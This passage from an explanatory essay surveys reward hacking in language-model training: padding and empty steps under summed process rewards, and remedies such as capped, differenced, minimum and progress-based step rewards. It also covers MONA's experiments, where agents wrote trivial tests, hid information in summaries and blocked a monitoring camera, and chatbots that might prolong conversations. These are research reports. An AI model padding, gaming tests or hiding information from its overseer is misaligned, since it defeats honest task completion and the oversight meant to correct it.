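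Heavy discounting would help prevent padding, as it did at Fido's door. A model that is ready to write its last step can collect 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 at once, while padding forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − γ). Padding earns more when γ is above about 0.85, but language-model training usually sets γ to 1.

Padding resembles a positive reward cycle, because the model collects reward for steps that bring it no closer to an answer. It isn't strictly a cycle, because the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the model never returns to an earlier state. But the model can still collect the reward repeatedly if the reward model scores the tenth restatement much like the first. Developers cap the length of a reply, so the loop can't go on forever. The plan that earns the most reward is therefore the one Fido would choose if he had exactly 11 steps, which is to waste time first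 and finish at the last moment.

Because the text only grows, no state can recur, and any set of step scores equals the change in some potential, namely the running total of the scores so far. Potential-based shaping also requires a potential of zero wherever an episode can end. Summed scores fail this second condition, because a padded solution ends with a higher running total than a short one.

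### What happened in training

Gao and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When they added the summed step scores to the reward for a correct answer, the model wrote longer solutions with more and more steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution began with sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but later included steps such as "ready" and "nothing". These scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but any positive score adds to the total, which reached 146.42. No step can score above 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

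The researchers then tested the model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus capped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer plus capped scores and differences | 31.4% |

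The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got much worse in later passes. To confirm the cause, the researchers manually inserted nonsense steps or copies of a middle step into a correct solution. The summed score rose, so the reward itself favoured padding.

Gao and colleagues used automatic labels, but the problem also occurred with human labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, and it gave negative scores to wrong steps. They used it to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. When they summed the scores, the model's training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% before training.

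This model failed in a different way. It learned to write preliminary thoughts about a problem and then not solve it, because the thoughts earned positive scores and each attempt at a calculation risked a negative one. Fido similarly walks faultlessly to a door and won't go through it, but he stays outside to earn more biscuits, while the model was also avoiding penalties.

Repetition has also appeared outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned a process reward for writing critiques that matched human ones. Late in training, it began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell, so the researchers had the program that compared critiques check for repetition first. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless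 repetition among the common ways models exploit rewards, but it cites Gao and Cheng for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided process rewards when it trained its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a model will inevitably learn to exploit a learned step score, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power. These reasons come from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and DeepSeek adds that its failures do not prove the approach can't work.

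DeepSeek instead used rules that checked the final answer and its format. The accuracy of its R1-Zero model on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's solutions also became much longer, although no rule rewarded extra steps. Researchers therefore have to check whether the added steps help before treating longer reasoning as padding.

### Changing how the scores combine

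The remedies replace the sum with a rule under which extra steps add no reward. In the following table, every step again scores 0.9, and the estimated chance of success before the first step is 0.5. Any reward for the final answer is added separately.

| Rule for the step scores | Five steps | Ten padded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 4.5 | 9 |
| Cap each at 0.9, then subtract 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
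| Add up the changes in score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Take the lowest | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Take the average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Add up their logarithms | −0.53 | −1.05 |
| Ignore them | 0 | 0 |

Each alternative removes the reward for this kind of padding, but several leave the model with another way to raise its score.

**Capping the scores.** Gao and colleagues' first remedy subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.9 or more earns 0, and a step that scores 0.2 earns −0.7. Neither padding nor good work adds reward, so the safest solution has as few steps as possible. Adding the logarithms of the scores, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, has a similar effect because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Knox and Stone warned that all-negative rewards can push an agent towards a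 bad ending. A large enough reward for the correct answer counteracts this if the model can find correct answers.

**Rewarding changes.** The second remedy subtracts the next step's score from the current one's. When the program adds up these differences from any step onwards, everything cancels except that step's own score. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. A TAMER agent likewise ignores future key presses when it chooses an action.

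Both remedies stopped the collapse, but step scores then added little. Gao and colleagues tried the two remedies together on six models. When each model gave its most likely answer, its accuracy on MATH was between 0.4 percentage points lower and 0.9 points higher than with rewards for correct answers alone.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, got more from step rewards by basing each reward on how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 60% gets a reward of 0.2, and a restatement that leaves it at 60% gets 0. Over a whole solution, the rewards add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, regardless of the number of steps.

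The chance of success depends on what finishes the solution. If the model in training finishes it, the step rewards only repeat what ordinary training already computes from the final answer. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different model or procedure, which they call a *prover*. A prover that is too strong does not help either, because it can succeed after almost any step.

They show this with a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any one is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose one step leaves Q at 10% and another raises it to 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With four attempts, the prover's chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap grows to 42 points. With 32 attempts, they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points.

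Models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters became more than 7% more accurate when trained with these rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and learned about six times as fast. This benefit is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues found, but the teams used different models and step labels, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The model learned to begin its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could still solve the problem after this line, so the line earned a positive reward without making any progress. The model kept doing this, although correct solutions would have earned more.

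Rewarding changes protects against padding only if the changes cancel. If a learned model predicts each change separately, its errors can add up. An error of +0.01 on each of 100 empty steps adds up to +1, the same reward as taking a problem from hopeless to solved. Knox and colleagues found the same weakness in their grid worlds, where scores that were all slightly too high created loops.

Cheng and colleagues valued each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Developers already used this rule to choose between finished solutions, so using it in training made the two consistent. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3% on the five tests, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct answers.

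At step 270, however, the model began to exploit the reward in another way, writing replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model's score for a step doesn't depend on whether more steps will follow, so these harmless openings scored high. Under the minimum rule, a reply with only one harmless step keeps its high score because there is no weaker step to lower it. The 49.3% came from a version saved before this happened.

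Cheng and colleagues then added checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%. Nearly all the gain over rewarding only correct answers came from one of the five tests, so the evidence is stronger for better stability than for better mathematical performance.

Averaging the step scores doesn't reward extra steps in themselves, but the model can change what counts as a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many tiny steps. If three steps are right and one is wrong, the average is 0.75, and splitting the three right steps into nine raises it to 0.9. Under a related rule that divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step, which could then earn the full score of 1.

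If training rewards only checked answers and ignores step scores, padding earns nothing. This requires a program that can check the answer, which developers have for many problems in mathematics and coding but not for career advice. It also doesn't guarantee tidy reasoning. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined checked answers with doubled process rewards, long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach correct answers at training step 361. The checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

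A developer can also use both signals but give step rewards only when the final answer is right. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one such method for writing code. This stops a model from collecting step rewards on wrong solutions, but if the step scores are summed, a padded correct solution still earns more than a short one. *Cliff* (2026) considers wrong solutions that begin with valid steps. It derives a condition under which lengthening the valid part can't increase the total, and its main experiments meet this condition by giving that part no positive credit. It also notes that a longer valid part may contain real progress, which a developer would want to reward. Rewarding that progress without also rewarding padding requires a judge who can tell the two apart.

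### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A different solution is to keep the step scores but stop the model from planning to collect later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the training algorithm maximizes only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This is equivalent to γ = 0. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer, as it does from the trainer in TAMER. Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's work and COACH as complementary findings.

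They want to prevent not just loops but *multi-step reward hacking* more broadly, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want by combining several steps, none of which would be enough alone. An overseer might approve of every step without noticing the plan.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same output, so that trivial code would pass. It received a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, making the code easier to write did not increase the reward for the test-writing step. The model received less reward but wrote better code.

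Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers repeated the training ten times with each, so the difference is good evidence that the longer planning horizon caused the exploit. However, the setting was artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. In a second two-step text task, a model given ordinary training learned to hide information in a summary for its own later use, while a model trained with MONA did not.

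In the third experiment, an agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. A far-sighted agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, collecting the reward twice. This is closer to Fido's case, because the agent gained by preventing the task from ending. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

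When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task. Moderate errors still left a range of horizons long enough for the task and too short for the exploit, but a designer would have to find that range.

MONA would remove a model's incentive to write an empty step for the sake of later scores, but it would not help if the empty step itself received the highest approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct exploits that need only one step, such as flattery. In the coding task, a model could still copy the expected outputs into its code.

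### Where approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using the actual results of an action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the summary task by letting a frozen model finish the job and using its result as approval. The exploit returned because the model in training learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen one, and they advise against constructing approval this way. Automatic step labels like Gao and colleagues' also come from letting a model finish the solution. The danger is probably smaller in mathematics, where a program checks the answer, than in tasks where the agent can influence how its result is judged.

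This advice conflicts with Liang and colleagues' use of hindsight for shopping chatbots, where the outcome exposed a lie told in a single conversation. Farquhar and colleagues worry about plans that corrupt the outcome measure. They prefer to rely on foresight and to handle single-step deception in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools. Which risk is greater depends on whether the agent can more easily tamper with the result or mislead a person who hasn't seen it.

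A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder and an overseer would probably have disapproved of. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for systems of that time, because the risks didn't yet justify the loss of performance. They intended MONA for more capable systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

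### Ratings over a whole conversation

A model can also get more reward in a conversation by not finishing. Suppose a user rates each reply 0.8 on average and leaves when the problem is solved. If training adds up the ratings, a chat of five turns totals 4 and a chat of ten turns totals 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an endless chat would total 8, so solving the problem at once would need a reward of more than 8 to be the better choice. A chatbot could then increase its reward by holding back part of an answer or asking unnecessary questions.

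This prediction holds only if the ratings stay positive, the training adds them up across turns, and the chatbot can influence how long the user stays. A user who gives negative ratings for wasted turns would remove the incentive, just as Fido's owner could by punishing the steps back.

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a discounted sum of rewards over turns as the common objective for conversational training. The usual practice of scoring each reply separately avoids the problem, but some newer methods for training on whole interactions carry reward back from later turns. For example, one scheme in *UserRL* (2025) credits each turn with the discounted rewards of the turns that follow.

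Other designs reward only the result. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes between one reward for the final outcome, one delayed reward that merges the outcome with intermediate rewards, and a separate reward for each turn. Merging the rewards wouldn't remove the incentive to prolong a chat if the merged total still grew with every turn. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a conversation earns reward only for events such as a solved problem or a purchase. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a purchase on the third turn is worth 0.81 at the start of the chat and one on the tenth turn only 0.39, so delay reduces the chatbot's reward.

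There is some evidence that models respond to rewards for extra turns. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by looking at selected frames over several turns. When the researchers added 0.2 to the reward for each turn, the average number of turns climbed to more than three. Around step 270, training collapsed and the average fell sharply. Adding a condition to the reward didn't stabilize training. The researchers deliberately rewarded extra turns, and no human user was involved, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary ratings would have the same effect.

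*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a setup closer to a real chat, with simulated users and a reward model trained on preferences. The chatbot learned to ask several questions in one reply and to offer the user a choice of options. It also learned these habits when the researchers trained it on single replies, where it couldn't gain from a longer chat. The reward model apparently rewarded the questions themselves, so adding up rewards over turns need not have caused the habits, even though they could look like attempts to keep a conversation going.

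Scoring each turn separately can miss how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), one language model played the user in five-turn chats and another judged the whole conversation at the end. Training that considered only the current turn could produce replies that seemed acceptable individually but made the conversation worse.

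None of these experiments tests whether summing human ratings makes a chatbot prolong conversations. To find out, researchers could train two copies of the same chatbot, one on the sum of the ratings for each turn and the other on a single rating at the end of the conversation, and compare how long each keeps talking after it could have solved the user's problem.
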